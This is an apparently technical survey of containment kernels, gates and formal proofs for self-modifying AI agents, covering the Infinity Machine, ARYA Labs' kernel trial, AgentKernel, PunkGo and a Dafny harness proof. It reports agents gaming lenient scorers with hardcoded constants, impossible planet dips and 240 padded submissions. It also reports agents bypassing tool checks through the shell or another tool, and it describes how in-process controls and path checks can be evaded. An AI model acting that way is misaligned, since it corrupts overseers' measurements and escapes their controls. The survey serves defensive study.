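The kernel also records tool calls and scores every solution in a fresh sandbox, instead of relying on the agent's reports. This prevents the failure that the Darwin Gödel Machine found, where the agent's own code supplied the evidence.

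Ganesan's kernel does only part of a containment kernel's job. It decides which edits the system keeps but leaves the isolation of running code to containers and cloud sandboxes, so these are also part of the trusted computing base. The kernel has no proof of correctness, and it had bugs. For example, the results of the first 16 research runs never reached the system's memory because two parts of the kernel looked in the wrong place.

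### How the gate judges an edit

The meta agent, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, reads the records of recent runs and proposes one edit. It must also state the evidence for the edit, the cause of the problem and which tasks should improve. The kernel then takes these steps:

1. It checks the files. The edit may change only files in the genome and at most 12 of them, and every kernel file must stay identical to the byte.
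2. It runs the edited system on two sets of small programming tasks. The held-in set has three tasks, such as colouring a graph, and the held-out set has two, such as packing items into bins.
3. It rejects the edit if the score on either set falls by more than 0.03, which Ganesan treats as noise.
4. It rejects the edit if the run costs more than 1.5 times as much as with the current version.
5. If the score rises by more than 0.3, it holds the edit for a person to review, because such a large gain is suspicious.

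Write $\Delta_{\text{in}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{out}}$ for the changes in the two scores, and $c$ and $c'$ for the old and new costs. An edit that passes the file check must then satisfy

$$\Delta_{\text{in}} \ge -0.03 \;\wedge\; \Delta_{\text{out}} \ge -0.03 \;\wedge\; \frac{c'}{c} \le 1.5$$

The kernel can always perform the file check correctly because the check depends on the text of the files, not their behaviour. The later steps test behaviour, and an edit that behaves well on five tasks may behave differently on a sixth.

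The following edit and all its numbers are invented. Suppose the records show that agents often work for an hour on a program that crashes at the end. The meta agent adds a tool, `dryrun`, that first tries each program on a tiny input. The edit consists of the tool, its test and a new sentence in the task agent's prompt.

| Check | Current version | Edited version | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
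| Files changed | – | 3, all in the genome | 12 | Pass |
| Kernel files | – | Identical | Identical | Pass |
| Held-in score | 0.62 | 0.66 | At least 0.59 | Pass |
| Held-out score | 0.70 | 0.68 | At least 0.67 | Pass |
| Cost | \$3.00 | \$4.20 | At most \$4.50 | Pass |
| Largest gain | – | 0.04 | 0.30 | No review needed |

The kernel accepts the edit, even though the held-out score fell slightly. It would have rejected the edit if the cost had been \$4.80. If the held-in score had jumped to 0.95, the kernel would have held the edit for a person to review. If the edit had also changed one character of a scorer, the kernel would have rejected it before running anything.

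These limits apply to each edit separately. If each accepted version becomes the baseline for the next, five edits that each raise the cost by 50% would raise it to about 7.6 times the original.

### The one edit that reached the gate

The gate has evaluated only one edit that the system derived from its own work. After the first 16 research runs, the system wrote four lessons for its playbook. One was to avoid repeating searches recorded in earlier notes, and another was to run a one-minute pilot before a long search.

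With these lessons, the held-in score rose from 0.927 to 0.944 and the held-out score stayed at 1.000. The cost rose from \$2.72 to \$5.50, a factor of 2.02, so the gate rejected the edit. Ganesan points out that with one run per task, the gain of 0.017 could be noise.

All of the system's research results, including four improvements on published records in quantum information, therefore came from the original genome. Ganesan concludes that there is no evidence yet that the system improves itself on these problems.

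There is also little evidence about how well the gate works as a safeguard. The four lessons were harmless, so the gate has not been tried on an edit that would have gamed its tests. The rule about human review could not have applied, because scores cannot exceed 1 and the starting score was 0.927. The largest possible gain was therefore 0.073, far below the threshold of 0.3. The held-out tasks could reveal harm but not improvement, because the system already solved them perfectly. Harder tasks would make the gate much more informative.

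### How agents gamed scorers they could not edit

The agents doing the research exploited lenient scorers four times, usually within a single round:

- One task was to build the smallest neural network that adds 10-digit numbers, measured by its number of parameters. An agent reduced the count from five to one in two and a half minutes by writing four of the parameters into the program as constants.
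- Another task was to find a larger quantum error-correcting code. The scorer gave partial credit for near misses, so an invalid code of size 25 scored 0.813 while a valid code of size 24 scored 0.80.
- In a search for planets, agents looked for dips in the brightness of stars. They claimed dips of 500 to 1,200 percent, although a planet cannot block more than 100 percent of a star's light.
- After Ganesan fixed that scorer, an agent worked out that it limited the credit for some kinds of discovery but not for single dips. It submitted 240 of them.

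In all four cases, the agents only submitted answers, as intended, and did not change the scorers' code. Of the 104 runs in the main research campaigns, 39 scored higher than the solution they started from, and eight of those 39 owed some or all of the gain to a scorer that Ganesan later corrected.

Ganesan credits two defences, hidden data and testing the scorers on known good and bad cases. The second probably deserves most of the credit, because hidden data stops an agent from fitting its answers to particular examples but does not correct a scorer that rewards the wrong thing. For problems with an exact check, the same scorer also produces the hidden score, so the hidden score has the same loopholes. The planet search used hidden observations, but the old scorer had inflated the hidden score too. A stricter scorer cut the hidden-data score for one set of claims from 77.5 to 21.75.

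In two of the four cases, the agents described the exploit in their notes or final message before Ganesan found it in the scores. Reading those notes is an easy way to find loopholes, but it works only as long as agents report their exploits this openly. Ganesan saw no attempts to read hidden data or escape a sandbox, but nobody searched the records systematically for them, so this is weak evidence that none occurred.

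### A score that ran backwards

The system also has an autonomous mode, in which an agent chooses a research problem and writes the scorer for it. Several checks replace the person who would otherwise approve the scorer. In one of three such runs, a scorer passed every check even though it rewarded worse answers.

The problem was to find a smaller sorting network for 31 inputs. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons, each of which swaps two items if they are in the wrong order, and the best known network needs 180 comparisons. The agent meant to give a score of 0 to a network with 186 comparisons and 1 to a network with 175, but it entered the two numbers in the wrong order. For a network with $v$ comparisons, the intended and actual scores were

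$$s_{\text{intended}}(v) = \frac{186 - v}{11}, \qquad s_{\text{actual}}(v) = \frac{v - 175}{11}$$

The record of 180 should have scored 0.545 but scored 0.455. A new record of 179 would have scored only 0.364.

The kernel tested the scorer on eight example networks, and the scorer correctly accepted or rejected each one. A second agent wrote 23 files designed to fool the scorer, which rejected them all. A third agent, which never saw the scorer, wrote its own program and confirmed that the final network sorted correctly. These checks showed that the scorer could recognise a valid network, but none of them tested whether it gave better networks higher scores.

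The search found no network smaller than the record, so the error did no damage. If it had found one, the system would have treated it as worse and left it out of the report. A simple check would have caught the mistake, because the kernel's examples already included valid networks with 180, 181 and 186 comparisons whose scores could be compared. Ganesan had made the same mistake by hand in another task, so the problem isn't specific to scorers that agents write.

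The checks still helped in another autonomous run, where the auditing agent found that the supposed record was out of date, which stopped the system from announcing a false discovery.

### What the operator changed

The kernel was immutable only to the agents. Ganesan changed it repeatedly during the project, and those changes mattered more than any the agents proposed to their own genome.

The clearest example is the list of search strategies. Agents that drew the "conservative" strategy often returned their starting record unchanged. Ganesan wrote new strategies for mathematics, and agents in the next session found one of the quantum results, expressing a certain state with ten terms instead of twelve. New strategies for machine learning also preceded a better result. Between sessions, Ganesan updated the notes on what agents had already tried, which was the main way to carry lessons from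 one session to the next.

It is hard to say how much each change contributed. The project had one author, used one model for the research agents, and ran one to three sessions per problem. Ganesan didn't repeat sessions with and without a given change, so some of the gains that followed the new strategies may have been luck.

The strategies probably belonged in the genome, not the kernel. An agent could have good reasons to change them, and doing so wouldn't let it alter its grade, which is Ganesan's own rule for what goes in the genome. Ganesan says the obvious next step is to let the system propose its own strategies through the gate. Putting too much in the kernel also reduces safety, because people then have to modify it more often, and their changes don't pass through the gate. Ganesan wrote the scorers and the rest of the harness with help from Claude, so a model's mistakes could also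 enter the kernel through that code.

### A protected grader can still be wrong

The reversed scorer would have passed any test for tampering, because nobody had altered it. A kernel can guarantee that the grader is the one its designer installed, but comparing files cannot show whether the grader was specified to measure what the designer wanted.

An agent that cannot edit its grader also cannot correct the grader's mistakes. AIDE² could repair a broken scoring script because its agent could influence the script. In the Infinity Machine, an agent that notices a fault in a scorer can only report it, and a person has to fix it. Several agents reported faults in the material they received, including a local checking program that crashed because parts of it had not been filled in. A system with a grader that agents cannot edit therefore needs a way for them to report problems and an operator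 who reads the reports.

A version that wins by gaming its tests still runs in the same sandbox with the same permissions as the version it replaced, so a wrong grade doesn't break containment by itself. The risk increases when people give the new version more access because of its score.

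## A separate process that approves self-modifications

The Infinity Machine's gate accepts an edit if the agent's test results hold up. The Unfireable Safety Kernel, from the American company ARYA Labs, instead decides whether a system may make an edit, however useful the edit might be.

ARYA Labs built the kernel to govern its own product, also called ARYA, which simulates physical systems such as telescopes and chemical plants. ARYA combines many small models, including equation solvers and neural networks, with a program that proposes, tests and applies changes to ARYA's own code. It is not a large language model. Dobrin and Chmiel (2026) first described the kernel in March, in *ARYA*. In June 2026 the company released the kernel's source code with a fuller account, and argued that AI agents of every kind need something like it.

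### A check within the agent's reach

Most controls on agents, such as system prompts, output filters and libraries that check each tool call, run inside the agent's own process. ARYA Labs argues that anything that influences the agent can reach these controls. Code in the same process shares memory, so code that an agent writes and runs there can replace the checking function or edit the rules that function reads. The company calls a system "escapable" if it has enough access to its own runtime to bypass, disable or rewrite its controls. A self-modifying system is the clearest case because it rewrites its own code as part of its normal work.

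Such a library also depends on the agent to call it. ARYA Labs cites a competitor's own example, in which an agent bypassed an output check by taking the same action through a different tool. Coding agents similarly used the shell to write files that their file tool had refused to write.

This argument is sound, but checks inside the process can still be useful. Kyvvu, a Dutch start-up, deliberately puts its check there. In IO+'s *This action is fine, except after that one* (2026), Kyvvu co-founder Maurits Kaptein describes a small library that compares each action with everything the agent has done so far in the task. It can stop an agent from sending an e-mail right after reading customer data, even if the agent is allowed to do each separately. This is a commercial version of Schneider's two-state monitor. It should work well when malicious text tricks an agent into misusing its normal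 tools, but much less well when the agent runs arbitrary code in the same process. A separate process could enforce the same rule if it kept a history and every relevant action went through it.

### The four requirements

ARYA Labs sets four requirements for a control that an escapable system cannot get around:

- The control runs in a separate process. The operating system's memory protection then keeps the agent's code from altering the check.
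- The control is on the only path to action and decides before the action happens. Otherwise the agent could skip the check or find another route.
- The control fails closed at two levels. For a single request, an error, a timeout or an invalid signature counts as a refusal. For the whole system, the agent does not start if the kernel is unreachable, a rule the company calls "no kernel, no agent". Otherwise an agent could free itself by crashing the kernel.
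- The control produces signed evidence of its decisions, which people can verify outside the controlled system. Otherwise a compromised system could invent approvals or erase the record of what it did.

The first two are close to Anderson's requirements that a reference monitor be tamperproof and always invoked. The list omits Anderson's other requirement, that people be able to analyse the whole mechanism. This omission is significant because the kernel's decisions also depend on a separate policy program, the signature code and the host's operating system.

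The second requirement is the hardest to meet. The company's press release, EIN Presswire's *The Ex-IBM Chief AI Officer Who Left in 2022...* (2026), lists four enforcement points that can each refuse an action: a web server at the network boundary, an application layer, a hook that runs before each tool, and the client library that contacts the kernel. The hook and the client library run alongside the code they are meant to control, so by the company's own argument an agent may be able to reach them. They help against mistakes and simple attacks, but the guarantee depends on the enforcement points outside the agent's process.

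Whether actions can bypass the enforcement points depends on how the operator sets up the system. ARYA Labs supplies a checklist, and a setup fails it if any enforcement point is missing. A background program also looks for actions that bypassed the expected points, but it can detect them only after they have happened.

### One request, from proposal to log

Suppose ARYA proposes a faster version of the module that calculates how a beam bends. The application is already running, so it was able to reach the kernel when it started. The March and June accounts together describe roughly the following steps:

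1. A first check, which takes about a millisecond, parses the new code and confirms that it doesn't alter a protected module.
2. Z3, an automatic theorem prover, checks safety properties of the change in 100 to 500 milliseconds.
3. The client library checks whether the kernel has been answering. If it has not, the library refuses the change without sending a request.
4. The kernel verifies the caller's key and consults the policy, which a separate helper program evaluates. The operator sets a ceiling on the system's autonomy, and the kernel refuses any change above it. A change to the safety-critical core also needs the operator's signature. The beam module is outside the core, so this change doesn't.
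5. The kernel signs a token that authorises the change. The token contains an expiry time and a number that works only once, so ARYA cannot save it for later.
6. The decision goes into a signed log, which a separate service keeps.
7. The client library verifies the token's signature. It treats a forged or missing signature as a refusal.
8. ARYA runs the new code in an isolated process for up to ten seconds, then runs the full test suite for up to a minute. If the code passes, ARYA introduces it gradually and reverses the change if performance drops.

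The ceiling in step 4 refers to a scale of six autonomy levels. At A1 people carry out every action, at A3 the system acts after a person approves, and at A6 it modifies itself under formal checks while people audit the results. The kill switch sets the ceiling to zero, which blocks every self-modification.

The kernel signs its token before the tests run, so the token shows only that the change is permitted. Other code has to discard a change that fails the tests. Dobrin and Chmiel include "safety validation" among the things ARYA can improve about itself. ARYA Labs' list of the safety-critical core's contents includes the policy, the autonomy levels, the self-modification interface, the compiled kernel and the list of permitted network routes, but not the tests. If ARYA can edit the tests, it could weaken the last two checks without touching the core.

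The log is a Merkle tree. The log service hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. Changing any old entry changes the root, so anyone who saved an earlier root can detect the change. The service signs each root, and according to ARYA Labs, an attacker who steals only one key cannot forge a root that an outside verifier would accept. This protection works only if someone outside keeps the roots and compares them.

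### What the proofs cover

The press release calls the kernel "verified", but the two results ARYA Labs proved about it with machine-checked methods are narrow and concern failing closed.

The first result is about a mathematical model of the gate. Write $\sigma$ for any state of the model. Z3 proved that

$$\forall \sigma:\; \big(\text{gate\_ok}(\sigma) \wedge \text{fail\_closed\_config}(\sigma)\big) \Rightarrow \big(\text{allow}(\sigma) \wedge \neg\,\text{transport\_error}(\sigma)\big)$$

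The theorem assumes that the gate is configured to fail closed. Under that assumption, the gate lets an action through only if the answer was "allow" and no communication error occurred. A second check confirmed that the model can also be configured to fail open, which shows that the assumption matters. Anyone who can change this setting can therefore remove the guarantee.

The second result is about real code. Kani, a tool that checks Rust programs for every possible input, verified one function in the client library's circuit breaker, a component that stops sending requests to a service that has been failing. The function's inputs are the breaker's state (one of three values), whether a waiting period has ended, and whether a trial request is already under way, so there are $3 \times 2 \times 2 = 12$ cases.

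| State of the circuit breaker | Cases | Proved result |
|---|---|---|
| Closed (normal operation) | 4 | May permit |
| Open (the service has been failing), waiting period not over | 2 | Always refuses |
| Open, waiting period over | 2 | May permit |
| Half-open (testing for recovery), no trial request under way | 2 | May permit |
| Half-open, trial request under way | 2 | Always refuses |

A person could check the twelve cases by hand, and ARYA Labs also has an ordinary test that runs through all of them. The proof's main advantage is that it applies to the function the production system runs, so there is no separate model that could stop matching the code. But a "permit" from this function only lets the client try to contact the kernel and doesn't approve a self-modification. The function's inputs come from other code that nobody has proved correct, and ARYA Labs lists as an open question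 whether those inputs stay accurate when the system is overloaded.

ARYA Labs tested the code that signs tokens, evaluates the policy and maintains the log, but did not prove it correct. By comparison, seL4's main proof covers nearly all of that kernel's C code.

Neither result shows that the policy is right, because both would still hold if the operator's policy left the safety-critical core empty. The kernel would then approve changes to its own rules. ARYA Labs also acknowledges that the kernel doesn't yet have a formal policy for which self-modifications to permit. The kernel currently protects the core and controls whether the system may modify itself at all.

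### The trial

ARYA Labs tested the kernel on an exact copy of its production system because the real one holds confidential data. The adversary could forge or replay the operator's approvals, create its own signing keys, disguise changes to the core, and send requests from anywhere in the application. The company assumed the adversary could not read the operator's real signing key or change the settings of the policy program.

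| Stage | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The decision function alone | 100 requests | No bypass |
| A clean virtual machine | 102 requests | No bypass |
| The full application with the compiled kernel | 6,038 requests | No bypass, including 3,015 forgeries |
| An adversary modifying the application | 1,000 self-modifications | All 704 on the core refused, 296 harmless ones allowed |
| The same adversary with the kill switch on | 300 self-modifications | All refused, including 91 harmless ones |

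The 6,240 authorisation requests in the company's headline result are the total from the first three stages. The attacks included forged approvals, replayed approvals, substituted keys and attempts to raise the autonomy ceiling.

The 296 approvals matter because a kernel that refused everything would also have stopped all 704 attacks. The kernel's decisions matched the company's own labels every time.

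According to ARYA Labs' technical account, the adversary was an agent built for the trial that acted through ARYA's interface for self-modification. ARYA's normal improvement program makes about ten changes and then stops, so it would hardly have tested the kernel. EIN Presswire instead describes ARYA itself as the adversary.

### What zero in 704 can show

Suppose that each attempt on the core has the same probability $p$ of succeeding, and that the attempts are independent. The probability that all 704 fail is $(1-p)^{704}$. The largest $p$ that is still consistent with this result at the usual 95 percent confidence level satisfies

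$$(1-p)^{704} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/704} \approx 0.0042$$

The trial therefore cannot rule out a success rate of about 1 in 235. At that rate, an adversary making another 1,000 attempts would have a 98.6 percent chance of succeeding at least once. To show that fewer than one attempt in a million succeeds, ARYA Labs would need about three million attempts, all of them unsuccessful.

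Even this upper limit is too low, because the attempts were almost certainly not independent. The kernel applies fixed rules, so if one forged approval fails, others of the same kind will normally fail for the same reason. All 704 refusals had the same stated reason: changes to the core require the operator's attestation. If the attempts used only eight different ideas, the effective sample size is closer to 8 than to 704, and the same calculation with 8 gives an upper limit of 31 percent.

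The success rate wouldn't stay constant either. An adversary that finds a flaw can use it every time, and one that reads the public source code can look for flaws without making any attempts. The trial is good evidence that the kernel handles the attack classes the company thought of, but it provides hardly any evidence about other classes, and more attempts of the same kinds wouldn't help.

ARYA Labs likewise describes its results as evidence of robustness against the tested classes, not as proof that the kernel is complete. It adds that the trial did not confirm whether approved changes took effect and persisted. This gap matters because a refusal contains a system only if an approval would have changed something. If the copy had applied none of the approved changes, the kernel's decisions would have looked the same.

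The company tested its own product on its own system and has a commercial interest in the result. It had not yet commissioned an outside team to attack a live installation. Other people can rerun many of the kernel's tests and the Kani proof from the published code, but they have to rely on the company's records for the containment trial, which they can't rerun because it used the company's larger system.

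### Nine differences after deployment

ARYA Labs wrote the kernel in Python and later rewrote it in Rust. Before switching, it sent the same 1,000 generated requests to both versions. The versions' signed answers matched byte for byte, except in four fields, such as timestamps, that were expected to differ. Both versions also rejected all 17 classes of attack in the same way.

After deployment, a daily test that sent requests over the real network connection found nine differences that earlier sampled tests had missed. They involved malformed requests, the order of checks, the reasons given for refusals and, in some cases, the decisions themselves. The company sorted them into faulty request handling, outdated test cases and logic errors in the Rust version.

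The company deserves credit for publishing this, and the daily test is sensible. But a perfect score can mean little. All 1,000 requests came from one generator, so the result is only as good as the variety of requests it produced. The 704 refusals have the same weakness.

ARYA Labs also published speed measurements. With 20 simultaneous requests, the slowest 1 percent took at least about half a second in the Rust version and 0.92 seconds in the Python version. A half-second delay is negligible for a change that needs a minute of testing, but it could matter for an agent that needs approval for every tool call. ARYA Labs required 99 percent of requests to finish within 10 milliseconds on the production machine, and the Rust version met that limit. It slowed down at 100 simultaneous requests, and the company hasn't yet measured it under sustained heavy load.

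### AgentKernel and PunkGo

Two other designs from 2026 are also called kernels for AI agents, but they control different things. *AGENTKERNEL* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes one that covers much more of what an agent does. The agent can reach its language model, tools and stored data only through three interfaces that the kernel controls. The kernel also holds the agent's private key, filters incoming text and tracks which memories came from untrusted sources.

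ARYA Labs' Unfireable Safety Kernel decides whether an action may go ahead but relies on a separate sandbox to limit what the action then does. AgentKernel sets those limits itself by turning each approval into a list of the files and network addresses the tool may use. Before the tool starts, AgentKernel installs this list in the host's Linux kernel through eBPF, a facility for running small checking programs there. The list also applies to any process the tool launches. A tool approved to read one file therefore cannot use that approval to read another, provided that the list is correct and Linux enforces it.

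Permissions can only shrink as they pass from one party to the next. If the developer, the operator and the current context allow the sets $S_{\text{dev}}$, $S_{\text{ops}}$ and $S_{\text{ctx}}$, the agent gets

$$S_{\text{eff}} = S_{\text{dev}} \cap S_{\text{ops}} \cap S_{\text{ctx}}$$

An operator who grants too much by mistake still cannot exceed what the developer allowed.

The trusted computing base that Zou and colleagues describe includes the kernel, the three interfaces, the Linux facility and a remote registry that issues identities to agents, and they do not claim that it is small. They haven't mechanically verified the security properties they state, and they leave it to the operator to ensure that the agent has no other route to its tools and data. They also allow operators to embed AgentKernel in an application as a library. An embedded kernel would be outside the model's prompt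 but might run inside the agent's process, which is the arrangement that ARYA Labs warns against.

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) presents PunkGo, a system that mainly keeps records. It checks whether an agent may perform a given type of action on a given target, then adds the action to a Merkle log. A proof that an entry belongs to a log of 10,000 entries needs only 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, and recording an action typically takes about a millisecond.

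However, PunkGo does not carry out the actions it records. An agent runs a program itself, then sends PunkGo the exit code and hashes of the input and output. PunkGo checks the format of this report but not whether it is true. If the agent never reports the program, PunkGo has no record of it, so PunkGo fails ARYA Labs' requirement to be on the only path to action.

PunkGo can also hold chosen actions until a person approves them. After approval, it checks the agent's permissions again in case they changed during the wait. This avoids relying on the stale permissions that Saltzer and Schroeder warned about. Each agent has a budget of "energy" that limits how much it can do, and if the person refuses, the agent loses 20 percent of the energy reserved for the action. This penalty is meant to discourage agents from flooding people with requests.

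PunkGo does not log attempts that exceed an agent's permissions. It rejects them in its first step, before it calculates or reserves any energy, so an agent could apparently probe its limits without using energy or leaving a trace. Zhang argues that the energy required limits such probing, but that seems wrong for attempts rejected this early.

Zhang supports PunkGo's five main properties with tests and proof sketches, not machine-checked proofs. The design assumes that nobody hostile has administrator rights on the computer, since an administrator could stop PunkGo and rebuild the log. A self-modifying agent often runs with its user's full rights, so an operator would have to remove those rights and sandbox the agent before relying on PunkGo's record of its actions.

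## A proof that covers every action an agent can request

ARYA Labs proved how one function behaves when its kernel stops responding, but not that the kernel's decisions follow a policy. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) model a small harness and prove that every effect the modelled harness produces follows its policy, whatever sequence of actions the AI requests. They believe this is the first such proof for an agent framework.

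The proof treats the AI as an oracle, a procedure about which it assumes nothing except the type of its answers. Moon and Varshney wrote the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and represented the AI as a method with no body that returns a value of type `Action`. Without a body, the verifier has to consider every value of that type as a possible answer, a technique called havoc. The proof therefore doesn't depend on the model's training or intentions. seL4's refinement proof similarly lets user programs do anything they have access to.

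Moon and Varshney chose this approach because most other AI safety methods depend on how a model has learned to behave. They cite experiments in which hidden bad behaviour survived safety training, and others in which a model's written reasoning did not reflect how it reached its answer. They compare a verified harness to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop by gravity when active control is lost.

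### The harness as a transition system

The theorem describes a harness as a labelled transition system:

$$\mathcal{T} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{E}, s^0, \to)$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions the AI can request, $\mathcal{E}$ the set of boundary events, and $s^0$ the initial state. The arrow stands for the possible steps, so that

$$s \xrightarrow[a]{e} s'$$

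means that if the AI requests action $a$ in state $s$, the harness may produce event $e$ and move to state $s'$. At least one step must exist for every state and action. A refusal counts as a step, and its event has no outside effect.

A trace is a sequence of steps that begins at $s^0$, with each step starting where the previous one ended. The havoc traces are the traces for all possible sequences of actions in $\mathcal{A}$. Any real AI, including one that acts at random, produces one of these sequences, so every run of the system is a havoc trace.

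The policy is a condition on one step, written $\Pi(s, a, e, s')$. Because the state can include a history, the policy can express rules such as Schneider's ban on sending messages after reading a file. It cannot express the rule that no secret may influence what outsiders see, because checking that rule requires comparing several runs. Moon and Varshney also exclude properties such as truthfulness, which depend on what the AI's words mean.

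### The theorem and its proof

The proof uses two transition systems with the same actions. The abstract model $\mathcal{T}_M$ describes safe behaviour without the details of any program, and the implementation $\mathcal{T}_I$ describes how the harness works. Each has its own version of the policy, $\Pi_M$ and $\Pi_I$.

The implementation refines the model if there is a relation $\mathcal{R}$ between their states and a relation $\mathcal{Q}$ between their events that meet these conditions:

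- **Start.** The initial states correspond: $(s_M^0, s_I^0) \in \mathcal{R}$.
- **Step.** If $(s_M, s_I) \in \mathcal{R}$ and the implementation can take the step $s_I \xrightarrow[a]{e_I} s_I'$, then the model can take some step $s_M \xrightarrow[a]{e_M} s_M'$ with the same action, where $(s_M', s_I') \in \mathcal{R}$ and $(e_M, e_I) \in \mathcal{Q}$.
- **Policy.** For every such pair of steps, if the model's step satisfies $\Pi_M$, the implementation's step satisfies $\Pi_I$.

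The model can match anything the implementation does, and if the model's matching behavior is safe, the implementation's is too. The relation between them connects events as well as states, unlike the one in the seL4 proof, which connected only states. Events are included because the policy is about effects.

The theorem has two assumptions. The first is that every step of every havoc trace of $\mathcal{T}_M$ satisfies $\Pi_M$. The second is that $\mathcal{T}_I$ refines $\mathcal{T}_M$. It follows that every step of $\mathcal{T}_I$ satisfies $\Pi_I$, whichever AI supplies the actions. The proof takes an arbitrary AI and an arbitrary run of the implementation with it:

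1. The two initial states correspond, by the start condition.
2. Suppose that the states before step $i$ correspond. By the step condition, the model has a matching step with the same action $a_i$, and the states after that step correspond too. By induction, the matching steps form a trace of the model.
3. All the actions in this trace belong to $\mathcal{A}$, so it is a havoc trace. By the first assumption, each of its steps satisfies $\Pi_M$.
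4. By the policy condition, each step of the implementation satisfies $\Pi_I$.

The argument is short because the hard work lies in establishing the two assumptions for a particular harness. Dafny checks both.

A corollary extends the result to the running program. If every outside effect of the program corresponds to an event in the model, a condition Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, then every outside effect follows the policy. Dafny cannot check this condition because it concerns the machine the program runs on.

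### Two requests to PocketFlow

Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, an open-source framework for building agents. Its developers say it has 100 lines of code, compared with 405,000 for the better-known LangChain. A PocketFlow workflow is a graph of nodes, each of which does one piece of work and returns a label. A loop then follows the edge with that label to the next node. The proof covers this loop for an interface with four kinds of action.

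The policy has three rules. The harness may read a file only if its path is under a chosen workspace folder $W$. It may call a tool only if the tool is on a list $L$. It may take another step only while the number of steps is within a bound $N$.

The state records the paths $r$ that the harness has read, the tools $t$ that it has called, and the number of steps $n$. The rules imply that the following invariant always holds:

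$$I(s) \iff (\forall p \in r:\; p \text{ is under } W) \;\wedge\; (\forall u \in t:\; u \in L) \;\wedge\; n \le N$$

In this simplified example with invented values, the workspace is `/work/`, the only tool on the list is `chart`, and the bound is 20 steps. The agent has taken four steps without reading any files or calling any tools. It now requests two files in turn.

| | Permitted request | Forbidden request |
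|---|---|---|
| Action | Read `/work/sales.csv` | Read `/home/ana/key.txt` |
| Is the path under `/work/`? | Yes | No |
| Event | Read `/work/sales.csv` | No effect |
| Paths in $r$ afterwards | `/work/sales.csv` | `/work/sales.csv` |
| Tools in $t$ afterwards | None | None |
| $n$ afterwards | 4 | 4 |

The invariant holds at the start because $r$ and $t$ are empty and 4 is less than 20. The permitted request adds one path to $r$, but only after the harness confirms that the path is under `/work/`, so the first part of the invariant still holds. The other parts also hold because they concern $t$ and $n$, which the request doesn't change. The forbidden request doesn't change the state, so the invariant holds after it too.

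This reasoning doesn't depend on particular file names, so Dafny can prove it once for every path. It can do the same for tool calls and steps. A request for a tool that isn't on the list produces an event with no effect. The harness takes another step only if $n < N$, so $n + 1$ cannot exceed $N$.

The theorem is primarily about the events, because an invariant about records would mean little if the harness could read a file without recording it. The invariant follows from the theorem. However, the theorem does not require the harness to grant permitted requests, so a loop that refused every request would also satisfy it.

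The phrase "under the workspace" allows for a specification gap. The rule in the formal theorem uses a function called `StartsWith`. If this function compares characters, as its name suggests, the path `/work/../home/ana/key.txt` passes the check, even though the two dots refer to the parent folder and the path leads to the forbidden file. A symbolic link inside the workspace, which is an entry that redirects to a file elsewhere, would cause the same problem. A programmer can prevent both by finding the file's true location before the check, but the proof would be valid without this precaution.

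### How language models wrote the specification

Instead of writing the models and proofs by hand, as the seL4 team did, Moon and Varshney built a pipeline in which language models do most of the work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explores the code, and Claude Opus 4.7 does most of the writing. The pipeline works roughly as follows:

1. It maps the workflow and writes a description of the interface between its nodes.
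2. It writes the safety property, based on this description and a trusted template. The template contains the three rules above and the fields they refer to.
3. It locks the property, then writes the remaining definitions and the refinement proof, now with access to the code.
4. It puts the result through three validation gates.
5. Dafny checks the final proof. If a gate or the proof fails, a language model may repair the proof file but nothing else, and the pipeline tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

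In step 2, an information barrier hides the implementation from the model. Without it, the model might write a specification that just describes what the code does. A specification like "the harness reads only the files that it reads" is true of every harness, so proving it would achieve nothing.

Moon and Varshney express the barrier's effect with mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Write $P$ for the property, $C$ for the implementation, $R$ for the inputs in step 2 and $\theta$ for the model's weights. Then

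$$\mathrm{MI}(P; C \mid R, \theta) = 0$$

so the property reveals nothing about the implementation beyond what the inputs and the weights already contain. This is weaker than it looks. The interface description in $R$ comes from an earlier phase in which a model explored the code. PocketFlow has also been public since 2024, so the weights may contain information about it. The equation would hold even for a model that knew the whole program by heart.

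The three gates look for specifications that Dafny would accept but that demand too little:

- **Resolution.** Dafny must be able to parse the files and check their types within 30 seconds.
- **Vacuity.** The pipeline makes a copy of the proof, removes nearly everything from its invariant and empties the proofs of its lemmas. Dafny must reject this copy. Dafny can prove easy statements without help, so if it accepts the copy, the specification demanded almost nothing.
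- **Discrimination.** A language model inserts a plausible mistake into the proof file, and Dafny must reject the result. Otherwise the specification cannot distinguish a faithful model from a faulty one.

The experiment used one workflow in which an agent reads files and another in which an agent chooses documents to consult before it answers a question. The pipeline processed each workflow with and without the barrier, for four runs in total. Every specification passed all three gates, and Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through a workflow. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, the units of text that language models process. The runs without the barrier used 25 to 56 percent more tokens than those with it, because the model also had to read the whole code repository.

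For the file-reading workflow, the barrier made little difference. Without it, the specification contained an extra condition, a more specific starting node and some comments that quoted the source code, but it did not become a mere description of the program, which is the problem the barrier was meant to prevent. The barrier is a sensible precaution, but the experiment is weak evidence that it is needed for its original purpose.

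The Dafny compiler translated the verified loop into Python. Moon and Varshney tested this version with both permitted and forbidden requests, and it recorded only permitted events. The theorem covers the operational model but not the running Python.

### A condition with nothing to check

A more serious problem is that the template lacks two fields that the document workflow uses. The workflow records the identifiers of the documents it has read in `docs_read`, and it may read only documents listed in `allowed_docs`. The template's closest match is the pair `tool_calls` and `allowed_tools`.

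With the barrier in place, the model adapted the template by treating each document as a tool and putting the document's identifier in `tool_calls`. The rule about tools then correctly required every document the agent reads to be on the list, although the documents were labeled as tools.

Without the barrier, the model could see that documents were not tools, so it left `tool_calls` unchanged at every step. The field therefore stayed empty. The rule about tools is

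$$\forall j:\; 0 \le j < |\text{tool\_calls}| \;\Rightarrow\; \text{tool\_calls}[j] \in \text{allowed\_tools}$$

If `tool_calls` is empty, its length is 0 and no $j$ meets the condition on the left, so the rule is vacuously true and holds whatever the agent does. The agent could have read every forbidden document without violating the theorem, because no part of the theorem was about documents. The specification included a correct comment that this workflow had no list of tools to check.

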